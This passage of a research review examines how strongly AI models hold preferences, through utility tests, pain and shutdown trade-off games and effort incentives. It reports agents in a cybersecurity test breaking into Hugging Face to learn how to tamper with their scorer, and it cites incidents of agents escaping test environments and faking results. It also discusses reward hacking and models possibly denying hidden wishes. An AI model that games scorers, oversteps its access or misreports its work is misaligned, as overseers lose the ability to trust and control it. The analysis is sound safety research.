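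In tests of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the models' utilities correlated highly with the original ones when the questions had typing errors, different labels or new phrasing, or were in one of six other languages. However, a correlation across many outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a kayak. The gap between the values a model places on lives in two countries could change considerably without lowering the correlation much. The tests therefore support the broad ranking better than they support any particular exchange rate.

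Other researchers have found that the prices models put on things are much less stable than their rankings. *PriceBench* (2026) measures how models that make bookings weigh price against quality. When the researchers gave Gemma2 9B a mild client persona, the value it put on quality rose from \$70 to \$215. When they had Phi-4 Mini reason before answering, that value fell from \$1,020 to \$147. These changes in format altered the size of the preference but not its direction. Two models also kept a strong habit of choosing by position. Given five options, Llama 3.1 8B picked the first one 61.2 per cent of the time, whereas models that responded to the options did so 2 to 10 per cent of the time.

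A preference can also look different when researchers change the form of the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function, measured in money, can account for a model's answers to every form of question, and concludes that the answers are inconsistent. The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* does not contradict this, because all those comparisons used the same form of question.

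### Points against pain

An older set of experiments measured preferences by what a model would give up. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, borrowed the idea from research on animals, which may put up with an uncomfortable temperature to get better food. They told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to get as many points as possible. They also told the models that choosing 3 would earn the most points but bring a momentary feeling of pain, at an intensity they varied from 1 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times, and without pain or pleasure every model always chose 3.

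Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched once it passed a threshold. The threshold is the amount of pain the model treats as equal to one point, since switching from 3 to 2 loses one point. The sharpness of the switch is how quickly the model's choices change around the threshold. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra unit of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06, which would lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent in one step. For Llama 3.1 405B the factor was 0.42, which would lower it from 50 to 30 per cent.

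Other models showed no threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose points over pleasure. This resembles a strict priority, but the experiment cannot establish one because only a single point was at stake. A model that gives up one point to avoid the mildest pain might accept that pain for a hundred points.

Keeling and colleagues also replaced the numbers with words, with some odd results. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78 per cent of the time when the pain was "extremely intense" and 8 per cent of the time when it was "excruciating". The researchers think the results support the idea that some models represent, in fine detail, how pain and pleasure motivate behaviour. They do not claim that the models feel anything. A model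 could learn such representations from human writing without feeling pain itself.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with consequences that might matter to an AI. Choosing 3 led to less computing power, restricted abilities, shutdown, deletion or more human oversight. In a separate test, choosing 2 earned free time. They tested eight models on all six consequences, which gave 48 combinations, and collected 50 answers at each of 11 intensities, including zero.

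The intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 combinations. Only 5 met the researchers' standard for a coherent preference, which required a steady adjustment or a clear threshold, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The researchers also varied whether the game was in its final round, to test whether models avoided shutdown only to keep scoring, but the results did not fit that explanation either.

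Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preferences. The result is hard to reconcile with a strong and general wish to survive, but a model may take the three points because it does not believe that a number game will get it deleted. In that case, we can't tell from its choice how much it would mind being deleted.

Newer work studies what happens inside the models. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reuses the pain and pleasure prompts to trace how one model reaches its decision, and *The Pain Axis* (2026) claims that models represent harm to themselves and act on that representation. On its own, an internal representation of pain is weak evidence that a model cares, because a model needs one to write convincingly about pain. The evidence is stronger if the representation also changes what the model does.

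### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model really wants an outcome, we might expect it to work harder when the outcome depends on its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities for outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality or adopting a policy. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, so the models' rankings were again very consistent.

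The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model did the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes.

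The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. The table compares this with other changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
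| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

Asking for more effort showed that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The models also responded to harmful outcomes, so they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote essays helped. Even at the top of the confidence interval, a preferred outcome would have only about a seventh of the effect of asking for more effort.

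Perhaps the models did not believe the sponsor was real, or perhaps they write as well as they can by default unless something in the prompt changes the kind of text they produce. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and their experiment measured only writing quality. They describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A preference may therefore affect which option a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

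*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a small model, Mistral 7B. When the researchers offered it money, its pre-task rating of its own motivation rose from 81.0 to 85.0, while its average performance fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. Encouragement raised the rating further, to 88.1, and left performance about the same.

### A wish for a high score, or a habit

Reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, so they might naturally come to care about the scores themselves. The usual evidence that they do is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. But a model may do this either because it wants the score or because training has made the trick a habit. Turner argues that rewarded agents need not want reward, which is consistent with both explanations.

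The clearest recent evidence about motive comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In a shorter account of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents' most common stated reason was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

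The agents kept looking for new ways to pass, which looks more like pursuing a goal than repeating a fixed trick. However, they were trying to pass a test, and this does not show that they wanted reward in the sense of having their behaviour reinforced. Some agents also risked failing their own task to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this unless it already expected to fail.

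The incident also gives little evidence of how strongly the agents wanted to pass, because many of them had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. To measure this, we would need to know how often they would cheat when honest work could also succeed, and how much they would give up to do so.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Such behaviour is therefore not a one-off, but the count combines acts that could have quite different motives.

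Several changes to a task would help distinguish whether a model wants a high score or is acting out of habit. The table shows the behaviour each explanation would predict.

| Change | An agent that wants a high score | An agent with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| The usual trick no longer raises the score | Drops the trick | Keeps using it |
| An unfamiliar trick would raise the score | Uses it once it finds it | Usually ignores it |
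| The agent is sure of full marks whatever it does | Stops cheating | Carries on |
| Cheating costs the agent something else it wants | Stops above some price | Cheats about as often as before |

The last change could show that an agent cares about an outcome only partly. Suppose an agent can cheat on a programming test, but only by leaving the user's program broken. If it cheats to gain 20 points but not to gain 10, a working program is worth between 10 and 20 points to it. If it cheats even when it gains nothing, habit explains the cheating better.

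Guaranteeing an agent its score, as in the proposal to satisfy wishes that are easy to grant, would not stop every kind of cheating. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research expects some reward hacking to be hard-wired and some to come from a mistaken belief about what the developers intended. Explaining the task more clearly might stop an agent with such a belief, but it would not remove a wish for a high score.

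Mallen also points out that an agent that cared only about its score would still work as hard as it could for a small bonus on top of a guaranteed reward. Dividing every reward by a thousand made no difference to the delivery robot for the same reason. If an agent eases off when only the bonus remains, its desire for a high score is probably competing with other drives, such as a tendency to finish quickly.

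None of these tests is decisive for a capable agent, because it may have learned a very general habit of working out how a scorer behaves and then satisfying it. Such a habit would adapt to new tricks, and might change when satisfying the scorer meant giving up something else. The more flexible the habit became, the less our predictions of the agent's behaviour would depend on whether we called it a habit or a wish.

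### When the average describes no one setting

The measurements so far treat strength as a single number for each model, but a goal may guide a model in one setting and have no effect in another. Suppose a model that books hotels will pay up to \$200 extra for a better room on a holiday and nothing extra on a business trip. Judging by its average of \$100, we would expect it to refuse a \$120 upgrade on either kind of trip, but it accepts on holidays. If a model always chooses comfort on holidays and the lower price on business trips, and half the questions concern each kind of trip, its average will make it look indifferent despite its strong preferences.

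How strongly a language model prefers one option can depend on the context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) compares choices between a premium product and a cheaper one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the share of premium choices by 248 per cent, while paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised it by 36 per cent. People respond to such cues too, so the models' preferences could still be real, but an estimate of their strength in one context may be badly wrong in another.

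*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than a single one. Some of its questions about jokes told the model to act as a professional comedian, and others did not. If a model switches between rankings, a single fitted scale mixes them, much as a reward model mixes the judgements of people who want different things.

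However, GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions after long software engineering records. But the model was still answering the same kind of question. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up a more demanding comparison, between preferences fitted to one-off choices and preferences fitted to behaviour in games. In a game, a model's choices may also depend on how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts later rounds and whether it tends to repeat itself, so they could differ from its one-off choices even if its preferences were the same.

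The proposal to satisfy an AI's wishes also depends on context. Mallen expects that the right offer may differ between conversation and programming, or even between programming tasks, so developers would have to measure it separately for each. They can do this only if the AI wants something they can give separately for each task. If the AI wanted to be stored permanently, developers could not honestly vary the offer between trials, because they would eventually either store it or not. They would have to rely on hypothetical questions or on what the AI said it wanted.

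### What a denial can show

Mallen's trial shows how hard such statements are to interpret. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of his proposal and a question about the Stamp Act of 1765. He offered it a choice between a \$50 donation to charity, with \$5 more if it answered the question well, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. By his account, Claude reluctantly chose the donation in one of two samples and declined both options in the other. In both samples, it said it did not have preferences of the kind he was looking for.

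There were only two samples, and in one of them Mallen had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble, so choosing the donation would not have been evidence of Claude's wishes. Claude had also read a document that described unintended preferences as something developers look for. A summary of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", which suggested to Mallen that Claude saw such preferences as unwelcome.

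The denial could still be accurate. Claude said that no desire for things like money or praise carried over between its conversations, and a model can choose consistently when asked without having a lasting desire. But Claude might have a wish that it cannot detect, or one that affects it only in other settings. Its statements about its wishes in a conversation are weak evidence of whether it would cheat to pass a failing test while writing code.

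A model's denial that it has hidden wishes is weak evidence if a model with such wishes would usually deny them too. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has hidden wishes. If it has none, it denies having any 95 per cent of the time. If it has some, it denies them 80 per cent of the time, because training has taught it to. A denial would lower the probability of hidden wishes only from 50 to 46 per cent, while an admission would raise it to 80 per cent.
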